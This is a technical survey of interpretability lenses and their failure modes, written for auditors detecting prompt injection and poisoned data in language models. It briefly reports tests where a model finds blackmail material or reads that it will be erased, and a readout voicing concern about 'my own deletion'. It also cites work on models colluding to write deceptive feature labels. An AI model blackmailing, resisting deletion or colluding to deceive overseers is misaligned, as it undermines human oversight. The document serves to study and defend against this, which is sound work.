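In the example $\mu = 0.8$, so the guarantee covers only one word. For 25 words, every pair of vectors would need a cosine similarity below 1/49, or about 0.02. Real vocabularies can hardly meet this condition. For example, a list of test-related tokens that the Anthropic researchers use in another experiment contains "fake", "fak" and "faker", and both "mock" and "Mock". *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) also notes that the directions of different tokens may overlap. Many particular sums don't need a condition this strict, so some decompositions may well be unique in practice. But if the method confuses words, it will tend to confuse those with overlapping vectors. Swapping "fake" for "false" would make no difference to an auditor, but "fictional" in place of "fraud" could change the whole interpretation.

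*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) helps to explain the overlap. Any matrix can be broken down into channels, each of which picks up one input direction $q_i$, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$ and sends it out along an output direction $p_i$. If we do this for the averaged Jacobian, the J-lens vector of a word with unembedding row $u_w$ is

$$v_w = \sum_i \sigma_i \,\langle p_i, u_w\rangle\, q_i .$$

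Each named direction is thus a mixture of channels, weighted toward the strong ones. Two words whose unembedding rows agree along the strong channels get nearly parallel J-lens vectors, even if the rows differ along the weak ones. This probably matters most in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens vectors occupy a small part of the space. A little over a third of the way through the model, the vectors spread over most of the space.

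The Anthropic researchers propose a way to compare two candidate J-spaces, for instance one from the ordinary vocabulary and one that also has phrases. They measure the distance from each activation to the nearest point in each space, then average the squared difference between the two distances. The measure is meant to compare the spaces, not the names, and it works for that. Two spaces can be close even if they share no vectors. In the example, the dictionaries {"money", "lie"} and {"money", "fraud"} are equally good on every activation that points between $a$ and $c$.

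### How many words belong on the list

The Anthropic researchers call their choice of $k$ somewhat arbitrary and vary it. They use 10 when they remove a model's most active J-lens vectors and 16 when they split the vector for a single concept. Their usual upper limit of 25 comes from measuring an activation's occupancy. They decompose the activation into more and more J-lens vectors, record how much each extra vector improves the fit, and repeat the process with a control set of random directions of the same size. The occupancy is the number of vectors at which the improvement from J-lens vectors drops below the improvement from random directions.

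The control is necessary because picking the best of many directions improves the fit even if the directions mean nothing. In a dictionary of 128,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a given activation would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with it and explain half a percent of its squared length. Twenty-five directions picked for their fit would together explain roughly 8%.

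Occupancy is near zero in the first third of the model. In the middle layers its median rises to a plateau of about 25, though it varies considerably between contexts. With that many vectors, the J-lens decomposition explains more of the activations' variance than the random set does, but the excess never goes above 10%.

So the middle layers contain structure that the J-lens vectors capture better than random directions. The researchers point out that several vectors may jointly represent one broader idea, so the model doesn't necessarily hold 25 ideas at once. In one experiment, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers looked at the top 25 words of the readout after each one. After only "shark", the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the listed words were unrelated, about six of those read so far appeared somewhere in the middle layers, but only one or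 two in any single layer. When they all came from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model was probably representing "animals", which the lens displayed as a list of animals.

The comparison with random directions doesn't test the names either. If we shuffled the labels, so that the vector for "fake" was called "recipe", the occupancy and explained variance would stay the same. The control may also be fairly easy to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so if the random directions are spread evenly, almost any dictionary taken from the model has an advantage over them. Random directions with the same covariance as the model's own would be a harder test. The researchers use a baseline of that kind when they examine autoencoder features.

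The short list can have a large effect on behaviour even though it accounts for only 10% of an activation's variance, because variance measures a component's size, not its effect. Still, most of the activation lies outside the list. Some of that remainder is grammar and bookkeeping, but some of it matters to an auditor. Dawlah and colleagues give deception as an example. The same concepts are involved whether the model means to trick its user or the user means to trick the model, and a sum of word vectors has no obvious way to record who is deceiving whom.

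The team tested for this with sentences in which one person does something to another. They trained linear probes to predict from the activation whether a given person was the doer or the recipient, and tested each probe on pairs of people that weren't in its training data. The probes were nearly always right on the full activations, but the split into words lost most of this information. On the J-space component, the probes did worse than on a random subspace of the same size in all three of the Qwen and Gemma models tested.

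### Directions that researchers name in advance

The J-lens vectors are only one possible dictionary. A common alternative is the difference of means. The researcher collects two sets of examples, A and B, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$d = \text{mean}(h \mid A) - \text{mean}(h \mid B).$$

The name of $d$ is the concept the researcher had in mind when sorting the examples. A big advantage over the Jacobian lens is that this concept doesn't need to be a single token, so "is the one being deceived" is as easy to label as "fake". The drawback is that $d$ contains every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones, as in the invented case where a direction labelled "attack" measured document length.

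Researchers can balance the examples to remove the unwanted differences they think of. Dawlah and colleagues wanted a direction for the doer of an action, so they used sentences in which the same person appears first or second, as doer or recipient, and in several grammatical constructions. Averaging over these sentences cancels word order and grammar, leaving the role. As a control, they shuffled the labels and computed the direction again.

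The Anthropic researchers build concept vectors in a similar way. They prompt the model with "Tell me about" and a concept, record the activation just before it answers, and subtract the average for 100 other concepts. When they decompose these vectors into 16 J-lens vectors, the J-space component accounts for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. For comparison, 16 vectors picked from 128,000 random ones would explain something like 6% in 4,096 dimensions. This baseline is lower in a wider model, and Anthropic hasn't published the width of Sonnet 4.5. Interventions give better evidence that the component is special, because it affects what the model reports far more than the remainder does.

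Decomposing a direction that already has a name gives a second name to compare with the first. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, did this for the "Assistant Axis" of Qwen3-32B, which is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average when it plays some other character. They computed the axis separately in 31 languages. Gradient pursuit chose "recommendations" or "policies" as the first word in 26 of them, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. When they ranked the whole vocabulary instead, the top was full of nouns related to assistance and the bottom was mostly Chinese literary terms.

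Yoo and colleagues conclude that most of the axes still encode the assistant. "Recommendations" fits that reasonably well, but "policies" and "subsidies" are less obvious, and someone who saw only these words probably wouldn't have guessed what the direction was for. The names also make the axes look more alike than they are, because the researchers use one label for all of them and the lens often gives the same first word. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranges from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743. Two independent English axes have a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili ones 0.886, so noise doesn't explain most of the gap.

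The Anthropic researchers have also used averages to make a dictionary of whole words, which they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would naturally come next. The researchers average the activations at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$, then compute

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. The names come from a list of words, as in the Jacobian lens, but the directions come from examples.

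In a test where a model discovers material it could use for blackmail, the top J-lens words include the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens returns "blackmail". But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the model's answer, as the tuned lens does, and it ranks a small set of words near the top in many transcripts where they are irrelevant. The researchers delete those words from the vocabulary, which they admit is not a principled solution.

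### Directions that get their names afterwards

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the activations themselves, without labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe the usual design. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

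The ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training pushes $\hat x$ toward $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero, and typically less than 1% of the entries are nonzero for a given input. Each entry is a feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. As with the J-space, the result is a sparse non-negative sum from an oversized dictionary. But training selects the autoencoder's directions for how well they rebuild activations, whereas J-lens vectors come from effects on the model's output.

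A trained feature is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers look for what the passages that activate it most have in common. They label a feature "mathematics" if it responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and "typos" if it responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". An autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand, so language models usually write and grade the labels.

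Kim and colleagues see two weaknesses in this arrangement. No ground truth exists for what a feature means, so a mistake shared by the labelling model and the grading model can go unnoticed. And when a label gets a low grade, it is unclear whether the label is poor or the feature never had a coherent meaning. Different labelling models often write contradictory labels for the same feature, and different grading methods can give the same label different grades. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels.

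Kim and colleagues' own tool uses three labelling models and three grading methods, treats agreement as a sign of reliability, and sends doubtful cases to a human. They tried it with three experts on 16,384 features. It sorts bad labels into those that miss a shared spelling pattern and those that miss a shared topic or tone. Some bad features respond to passages with nothing in common, while others split a single concept between them with no meaningful boundary. As they acknowledge, agreement is only a stand-in for correctness, because the models may share biases.

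Arbitrary splits are a particular problem for an auditor because each half looks fine when inspected alone. In a related failure called absorption, a feature follows a concept except in some cases, where another feature is active instead. For example, a feature labelled "fraud" might respond to every kind of fraud except forged invoices, which activate a separate invoice feature. The label would be right whenever the "fraud" feature was active, but the feature could be inactive even when the model had detected fraud.

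The dictionary also depends partly on chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the known problems of autoencoders, that features can change with the random seed used in training. A label therefore belongs to one trained autoencoder, and another trained on the same model may have no matching feature. J-lens vectors have less of this problem because the vocabulary fixes their labels and, in the tests with different numbers of prompts, the lens changed little with more data.

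*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating a label as a hypothesis. The tester should predict which new inputs will activate the feature, and include hard negatives, which resemble the positive cases but lack the property. For a "fraud" label, these could be honest financial reports that use the same vocabulary. The survey also points to controls that replace parts of the autoencoder, or the language model itself, with random values. If labels for a randomised model get grades as high as labels for a trained one, high grades aren't evidence that the features reflect what the trained model learned.

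Another check is to run an autoencoder's directions through the Jacobian lens and see whether the lens words match the autoencoder feature labels. The Anthropic researchers did this and measured how sharply each direction's scores peak on a few words, using excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and large when a few scores stand far above the rest. One feature with an automatic label about numeric constraints and ranges has an excess kurtosis of 20.9. Its top lens words are "limits", "limit", "Limit" and "lím", and it is active on phrases like "strictly positive", where the model isn't about to write "limit". The label is based on passages that activate the feature, and the lens words are based on its effects on the output, so their close agreement supports the name better than either would alone.

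Such agreement is uncommon. At most about 15% of features in any layer have sharply peaked scores, after leaving out those that mainly drive the next token. A feature labelled as the first digit of a page range in an academic citation scores only 0.5, and the words that the lens returns for it are unrelated to page numbers. The lens still produces a top word for this feature because it ranks the whole vocabulary for that direction.

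## What the projection itself adds or hides

The Jacobian lens uses an averaged Jacobian and a fixed vocabulary to turn an activation into words, and both can introduce errors. Averaging over prompts can cancel a strong effect completely, or indicate the opposite of the real effect on a particular prompt. The lens also gives every activation a top-ranked word, even when no word fits. An auditor can't tell from the readout alone which words are wrong.

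### Which directions survive the averaging

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, by Ostrow and colleagues, works out which directions keep their influence when many Jacobians are averaged. It uses methods from the study of dynamical systems for measuring how fast a small disturbance grows or dies out. Here the disturbance is a small change to a middle-layer activation, which can spread to later layers and to later positions in the text.

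Write $K_{c,\tau}$ for the Jacobian that gives a nudge's effect on the final activation $\tau$ tokens later, in context $c$ (one position in one prompt). Let $G_c$ be the average of $K_{c,\tau}$ over all the later positions. For a nudge $v$ of length 1, they define

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_c\, G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}.$$

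The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later token, and it drops towards 0 if the effect keeps changing direction. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures the same kind of agreement between contexts. Multiplied together, the three give the length of $Jv$, where $J$ is the averaged Jacobian. The most that $J$ can stretch any nudge of length 1, its leading singular value, is therefore

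$$\sigma_1(J) = \max_{\|v\|=1}\; \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

The next singular value is the maximum of the same product over nudges perpendicular to the first one, and so on.

For example, suppose a nudge changes the final activation along a single direction. In one prompt, the change is 4 at the next token and −2 at the one after. In another prompt, it is −3 at both. The average size of these four effects is 3. Averaging within each prompt gives 1 and −3, whose average size is 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. Averaging those two numbers gives −1, so the context coherence is 1/2. The averaged Jacobian therefore gives an effect of size $3 \times 2/3 \times 1/2 = 1$, a third of the average size of the four effects.

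The formula's denominators cancel, so it is an identity that holds for any set of Jacobians, whatever the model. Its usefulness depends on which kinds of information have high coherence. Ostrow and colleagues expect the topic of a document to have high lag coherence and the type of the current word to have low lag coherence. They also use their theory to explain a result from Anthropic, which prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens returned "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". A subject that the model represents throughout a passage should survive the averaging.

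### Strong channels pull words towards them

A word's J-lens vector is a mixture of the averaged Jacobian's channels, each weighted by its strength and by how well it matches the word. A strong channel can therefore dominate the vector's direction even if it matches the word poorly.

Suppose a model has two channels, one of strength 5 for "this text is about finance" and one of strength 0.5 for "this document is not genuine". The word "forged" matches the finance channel's output at 0.2 and the forgery channel's output at 1, so its J-lens vector gives finance a weight of $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ and forgery a weight of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. "Forged" then scores 2 on an honest annual report with two units of finance, but only 0.5 on a forged love letter with one unit of the forgery signal.

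The higher score is correct by the lens's definition, because in this model, activations that represent finance make the word "forged" more likely later on, averaged over many texts. But an auditor would wrongly read the score as a sign that the model had classified the report as a forgery.

A direction's weight in the lens also does not indicate how much of the activations' variance it explains. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional model. Nudges along the first dimension always have the same effect, while the effect of nudges along the second changes sign across tokens and contexts. The averaged Jacobian keeps only the first dimension, so every word's vector points along it. If the activations have variance $\beta$ along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the lens's directions can capture a share $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the total variance. That share is about 1%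 for $\beta = 0.01$ and 99% for $\beta = 100$, even though the Jacobians are identical in both cases.

They describe this as consistent with Anthropic's finding that the J-space never explains more than 10% of the variance. It is consistent, but the finding doesn't support the theory, because the proof allows any percentage. The proof does rule out arguing that the J-space must be unimportant because it is small, or that a larger one would be more faithful.

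### A strong effect that cancels

Context coherence matters most for attacks, because the same text can call for opposite behaviour depending on where it comes from. Take two contexts with the Jacobians

$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the first coordinate stand for "comply" and the second for "instruction". Context A is a message from the user, where detecting an instruction makes the model much more likely to comply. Context B is a web page, where detecting an instruction has the opposite effect on a well-trained model. The two matrices average to the identity, so the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens in this example.

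An activation of $(0,1)$ represents only an instruction. Its real effect is $(2,1)$ in the user's message and $(-2,1)$ on the web page. The lens gives $(0,1)$ for both, so an auditor reads "instruction" and can't tell whether the model is inclined to follow it. The effect of the "instruction" direction is more than twice as large as that of the "comply" direction ($\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ against 1), but its context coherence is only $1/\sqrt5$, and both directions have the same weight in the average.

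The two effects cancel completely only because the two contexts are equally common. If 90% of the texts used to fit the lens resembled the user's message, the top-right entry of the average would be $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.6$. The lens would then return $(1.6, 1)$ for the instruction on the web page. It would rank "comply" first because of the mix of texts used to fit it, although the real effect in that context is to make compliance less likely.

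*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* shows that the averaged vector for a word is the steepest first-order direction for raising the word's score on average across contexts. It can still be a poor guide to any single context. In the balanced case, the averaged vector for "comply" is $(1,0)$, while the steepest directions in the two contexts are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$.

To see how averaging affects real models, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The texts included news, recipes, poems, contracts and code. In all four models, the average had visibly different singular values and singular vectors from the individual Jacobians. They also constructed a case in which every individual matrix has a few strong channels and many weak ones, but all the channels of the average are equally strong. The comparison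 on real models doesn't show whether the effects lost in averaging include anything an auditor would want to know.

### A test with known variables

Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose visible tokens depend on hidden variables. They used three independent variables, each moving around a ring of two or eight positions. At each step, a variable either continues at its usual speed or jumps to a random position. Some tokens reveal the positions and the rest are blank, so good prediction requires keeping track of earlier positions and using them to estimate the current ones.

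For this process, they could derive the lens of an ideal predictor exactly. They also trained small two-layer transformers on the same sequences and fitted a lens to each. The theory predicts the order of the weights in a transformer, but not their exact values.

The experiment varied the magnitude by giving the three variables different chances of continuing undisturbed (0.8, 0.9 and 0.95), and otherwise kept them all stationary. The lens's strongest directions matched the three variables in the predicted order in every training run.

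To vary the lag coherence, they set the speeds to 0, 2 and 4 positions per step on a ring of eight. A variable with speed 4 moves to the opposite side of the ring at every step, so the effect of an observation on later predictions reverses each time. If on average 80% of an observation's influence survives each step, their formula gives this variable one ninth of the weight of a stationary one. The predicted order held in every run at the lower of the two layers they examined, and in all but one run at the upper layer.

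The test of context coherence gave less clear results. A second signal, the key, sometimes flipped the value a token displayed, so the same token could mean opposite things. The predicted order held again, but several of the lens's directions matched the key, or whether the current token was blank, instead of the hidden variables. For the variable that was flipped half the time, the ideal predictor has a context coherence of 0, but the transformers' was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to process information in a way that doesn't depend on context. If so, cancellation would be less of a problem in practice than the two matrices above imply.

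They also predicted how persistent a stationary variable has to be before it overtakes a moving one in the lens. The prediction was exact for the ideal predictor and off by up to about 0.07 for the transformers. This is good evidence that the three factors determine the order of the lens's directions in simple models. They acknowledge that they studied only toy models, in which they could adjust each factor. Nobody has measured the factors for something like "this page contains an attack".

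The theory also suggests a way to recover fast-changing information. An effect of +1, −1, +1, −1 at successive tokens averages to zero, but if we multiply it by the same alternating signs first, it averages to 1. The ω-J-lens generalises this trick to any frequency $\omega$:

$$J^{\omega} = \mathbb{E}_c\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} e^{-i\omega\tau}K_{c,\tau},$$

where $H$ is the number of later tokens in the average. With $\omega = 0$ this is the ordinary average, and $\omega = \pi$ gives the alternating signs. In the toy transformers, changing $\omega$ brought out the variables that moved at the matching speed. Ostrow and colleagues propose using such lenses to study syntax in language models, but they haven't tried it. The ω-J-lens does nothing about effects that cancel between contexts, for which they suggest looking for directions with low context coherence.

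### Does the lens predict what the model will say later?

Yan and colleagues instead argue that the lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's later outputs. This relies on their proof that the averaged Jacobian equals a least-squares regression when activations are Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are known to be non-Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

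The objection is correct about the equality. However, Yan and colleagues also derive the exact gap between the regression matrix $W^*$ and the averaged Jacobian for other smooth distributions:

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\;r(h)^\top\big].$$

Here $r(h)$ measures how much the slope of the log density at $h$ differs from that of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The gap is large if activations with large $r$ also tend to come before unusual outputs. Since the approximation gets worse further from the output, the account is most convincing in the late layers, where the logit lens already works. Activations at other positions also influence the output, and this separate problem remains.

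The product formula of Ostrow and colleagues doesn't depend on how activations are distributed, but its average starts at the token after the nudge, while the original lens also includes the nudged position. Pairs in which the nudge and the measured effect are at the same position make up less than 2% of all pairs in a 128-token sequence, but Yan and colleagues find that they are among the pairs with the strongest effects, particularly in later layers.

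They measure a pair's strength by the squared size of its Jacobian, which they call its energy. They regard the weak pairs as noise and propose leaving them out of the average.

To test this, they fitted lenses for Qwen3-8B on 200 texts and used the six kinds of prompts from the Anthropic comparison. For each prompt, they counted the cells (each a layer and token position) in which a hidden word was among the top ten. They also counted how many consecutive layers, counting back from the last, ranked the correct next token first.

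| Pairs in the average | Cells showing the hidden word | Last layers with the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| All except same-position | 15.02 | 0.63 |
| Same-position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |

Keeping the strongest 20% raises the number of cells by 18%. Most of the gain comes from translation (40.07 to 48.40), arithmetic (12.82 to 17.36) and typos (14.40 to 19.03). The multi-step facts, which are closest to the "spider" example, show no gain (16.58 to 16.35).

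A higher count also doesn't show that a lens is more faithful. A lens that printed the hidden word in every cell would get a perfect result, because the measure has no penalty for a word appearing where it doesn't belong. The filter doesn't prevent cancellation either. The matrices $K_A$ and $K_B$ above have the same energy, so the filter would keep both or drop both.

Yan and colleagues hoped to separate next-word prediction from the display of hidden concepts by removing the same-position pairs or keeping only those, but both abilities declined when they removed the pairs. The last row of the table also counts against the invited reviewer's view that most of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from effects on future tokens. With no future tokens in the average, the lens still showed the hidden word in 91% as many cells. This doesn't settle the matter, because the measures and models differ.

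### Every activation gets a list

Ranking 128,000 words by score always puts some word first. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the highest would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The top word can therefore score far above average by chance.

One safeguard is to check whether the readout has a sharper peak than noise would. The Anthropic researchers measure this by excess kurtosis, as they do for autoencoder features. In readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is near zero in the first third of the layers, rises after that and falls again in the last few. Low kurtosis can identify a list of words that is probably noise, but high kurtosis doesn't show that the top word is the right one.

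Even in the middle layers, the Anthropic researchers sometimes can't interpret the top words. They don't know whether these words come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise. In their experience most readouts make sense, but they haven't counted how many do. Without a count, it is hard to tell how representative the published examples are, since researchers naturally show the ones they can interpret.

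An intelligible word can still mislead readers about what it refers to. In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python. They compared the lens score for "python" with the score from a probe for the programming language. They had built the probe from real code examples and removed its J-space component. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 texts for each. The instruction typically raised the lens score for the property's name by several standard deviations, while the probe score stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline.

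Texts that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, but for some properties the name hardly appeared in the lens. A past-tense sentence, for instance, raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, yet "past" ranked far down in the lens. The lens can also return "python" for code that the model still represents as JavaScript. A word in the readout therefore shows that the model represents the concept, but other evidence is needed to show that it represents the text as having that property.

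### Concepts longer than a token

The model can represent a concept that no single token names, and the lens then returns a fragment of the name at best. For a prompt whose hidden step is photosynthesis, the closest token the Anthropic researchers found in the readout was "phot". They suspect that such concepts also explain some of their failed interventions, because the direction the model uses may not match any single token's vector.

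It isn't obvious how to extend the Jacobian lens to names longer than one token. The probability of a phrase depends on the tokens the model has already produced, so computing a derivative for the whole phrase would require sampling its first tokens. The template lens avoids derivatives by using averaged activations. The Anthropic researchers compared the two lenses on 126 prompts with hidden concepts one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens found single-token concepts well but got sharply worse as the names got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens worked about equally well at every length and was only slightly worse than the Jacobian lens on single tokens.

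The theoretical argument for the template lens uses the same result about Gaussian distributions as the account by Yan and colleagues, so the same objection applies. The Anthropic researchers concede that the assumptions don't hold exactly. The template lens also takes a lot of computation, at a few hundred runs of the model per word. Someone has to choose the words in advance, so an auditor would have to think of "data poisoning" before the lens could find it.

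The oracle lens removes this last restriction. The Anthropic researchers first train a model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into the vector that the template lens would give it. They then freeze the reconstructor and train a second model, the oracle, to generate phrases from an activation. They reward the oracle when a non-negative weighted sum of the phrases' vectors comes close to the activation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explain on average 31% of the variance in activations after the activations are rescaled so that every direction varies equally.

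The oracle lens produces results that are much easier to read than a list of tokens. In a test where the model reads an email saying its operators will erase it, the lens returned "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the email's timestamp. When the researchers let the model continue from there, it produced only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". They suspect that freezing the reconstructor makes invented content less likely than in methods that train both models together.

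This is plausible, but a frozen reconstructor doesn't make the phrases unique. Even the ordinary vocabulary often allows several equally good descriptions of an activation, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than $10^{20}$ four-token phrases. The reward depends only on how well the sum fits, so if "my own deletion" and "the end of this project" had similar vectors, the oracle could return either. A reader would draw very different conclusions from the two, and a fluent first-person phrase is more persuasive than the token "delete".

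*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* also starts from the Jacobian lens to read concepts whose names span several tokens. Even with longer names, a list of separate entries doesn't record how the entries relate to one another, which is the gap Dawlah and colleagues found.

### Related words arrive together

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* notes that several tokens can score highly for the same activation because their directions overlap. In the experiment with 80-word lists, for example, a few animals were enough to fill the readout with animals the model had not yet read. The Anthropic researchers counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 in any of the about 14 layers they sampled from the middle range. This criterion is generous, since up to about 350 different words could meet it.

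They then changed the category partway through the list. After eight animals, a single color word filled the readout with colors and removed most of the animals. In lists of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Individual words lasted much longer than in lists of unrelated words. The change of category cleared them, not the number of words the model had read since.

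The Anthropic researchers interpret the listed animals as standing for their shared category, but overlap between the vectors for "shark" and "whale" could also produce some of this pattern. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an auditor can see "whale" in the readout when the text mentions no whale and the model isn't representing whales in particular.

The readout for the suspicious search results included "fake", "false", "fraud" and "poison", as well as the Chinese character for "fake". These could be separate findings that support each other, but they could equally be several labels for a single state, something like "this isn't right". In that case "poison" doesn't show that the model suspected someone of planting harmful data, just as "whale" doesn't show that it had read about whales. The number of related words in a list is therefore a poor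 measure of how strong the evidence is.

### Are the early layers really empty?

In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens returns mostly noise. The Anthropic researchers take this as a sign that the J-space begins to work as a workspace only at about layer 38, on their scale from 0 to 100. Near that depth, the readouts develop sharp peaks, the top word starts to persist from one token to the next, and the J-lens vectors spread out over most of the space.

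However, all of these measurements use the lens, and the researchers warn that the pattern may be an artefact of it. Either the early layers contain no content that the model could put into words, or they do and the lens fails to read it. The second possibility is plausible because the errors Yan and colleagues measured are largest in the early layers, where the J-lens vectors are also crowded into a small part of the space.

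In reply, the Anthropic researchers offer an experiment with a measurement that doesn't depend on the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a weighted average of the input vectors of two country names, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and gradually increased $\alpha$ from 0 (all country B) to 1 (all country A).

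At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. With $h_\alpha$ for the activation at a given blend, this is

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\langle h_\alpha - h_0,\; h_1 - h_0\rangle}{\|h_1 - h_0\|^2}.$$

The score is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by construction. In the early layers it rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so the model was carrying the blend forward mostly unchanged. From about layer 38 it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of $\alpha$.

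The researchers also looked at single trials with the most ambiguous blend, because an average over many sentences could look smooth even if individual ones switched sharply, or look sharp even if they changed gradually. In early layers, most trials were near 0.5. Halfway through the model, the J-space component had settled on one country or the other in most trials, while many of the remaining components were still in between. By the middle of the workspace layers, both had settled.

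This is evidence that something changes in the model at around this depth, and not only in the lens. Two details make the boundary look less definite. The range of $\alpha$ over which the activation switches narrows steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the change is well under way before layer 38. And when the input is a single unblended country, the lens starts to show its name after only a few layers, so it can read at least some content in the region that is supposed to be empty.

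The experiment also tests a fairly specific case, in which a country's name is already in the input and the model only has to settle which of two it is. Recognising that a search result is fabricated requires an inference from the text, and the experiment doesn't show at which layer the model first makes such an inference. The Anthropic researchers still list the role of the early layers as an open question. A probe trained on early activations from attacks and matched benign inputs could be used to test for this information without going through the vocabulary.

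## How separation between attacks and benign inputs is measured

A detector has to make one decision per input, but a 500-token web page produces 20,000 activations in a 40-layer model, and a lens scores the whole vocabulary for each one. The detector's builder chooses which scores to keep and how to combine them, and these choices can greatly change the published results.

### From activations to one number

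Researchers choose layers and token positions, such as the last token of the prompt in one middle layer. They score each concept at each one, for example with the J-lens vector for "injection", and then combine the scores into a single number for the input.

How a detector combines scores across positions can change which input looks more suspicious. Suppose "injection" scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 at four positions in a web page with one planted sentence, and 0.4 at all four positions in a harmless article about computer security. The attacked page looks more suspicious if the detector takes the highest score (0.8 against 0.4), but the harmless article does if it takes the mean (0.4 against 0.3).

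Many detectors leave the combination to a classifier. If $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_n(x)$ are the concept scores for input $x$, logistic regression computes

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \beta_1\phi_1(x) + \dots + \beta_n\phi_n(x))}}$$

and picks the weights $\beta_j$ that best separate labelled attacks from labelled benign inputs. The classifier doesn't care what the concepts mean. If "poison" happened to score *lower* on the attacks in the training examples, it would get a negative weight and help the detector just as much.

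### An AUROC by hand

Suppose a detector gives three attacks the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign inputs the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair an attack with a benign input. The attacks at 0.9 and 0.7 beat all three benign inputs, which makes six wins. The attack at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.6. The AUROC is the share of pairs that the attack wins, so it is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

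The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing 0.9 to 900 would leave it at 8/9. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores have different scales. It also requires no threshold, but a filter in actual use does, and the choice of threshold changes the filter's errors without changing the AUROC. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector flags two of the three attacks and one of the three benign inputs. At 0.65 it flags the same two attacks and no benign inputs, and at 0.35 it flags all three attacks and one benign input.

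### When attacks are rare

The detection rate $T$ is the share of attacks that a filter flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of benign inputs that it flags. How many alarms are real also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all inputs that are attacks:

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacks and 99,900 benign inputs. A filter that flags 90% of attacks and 1% of benign inputs would flag 90 of the attacks and 999 of the benign inputs, so 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be real.

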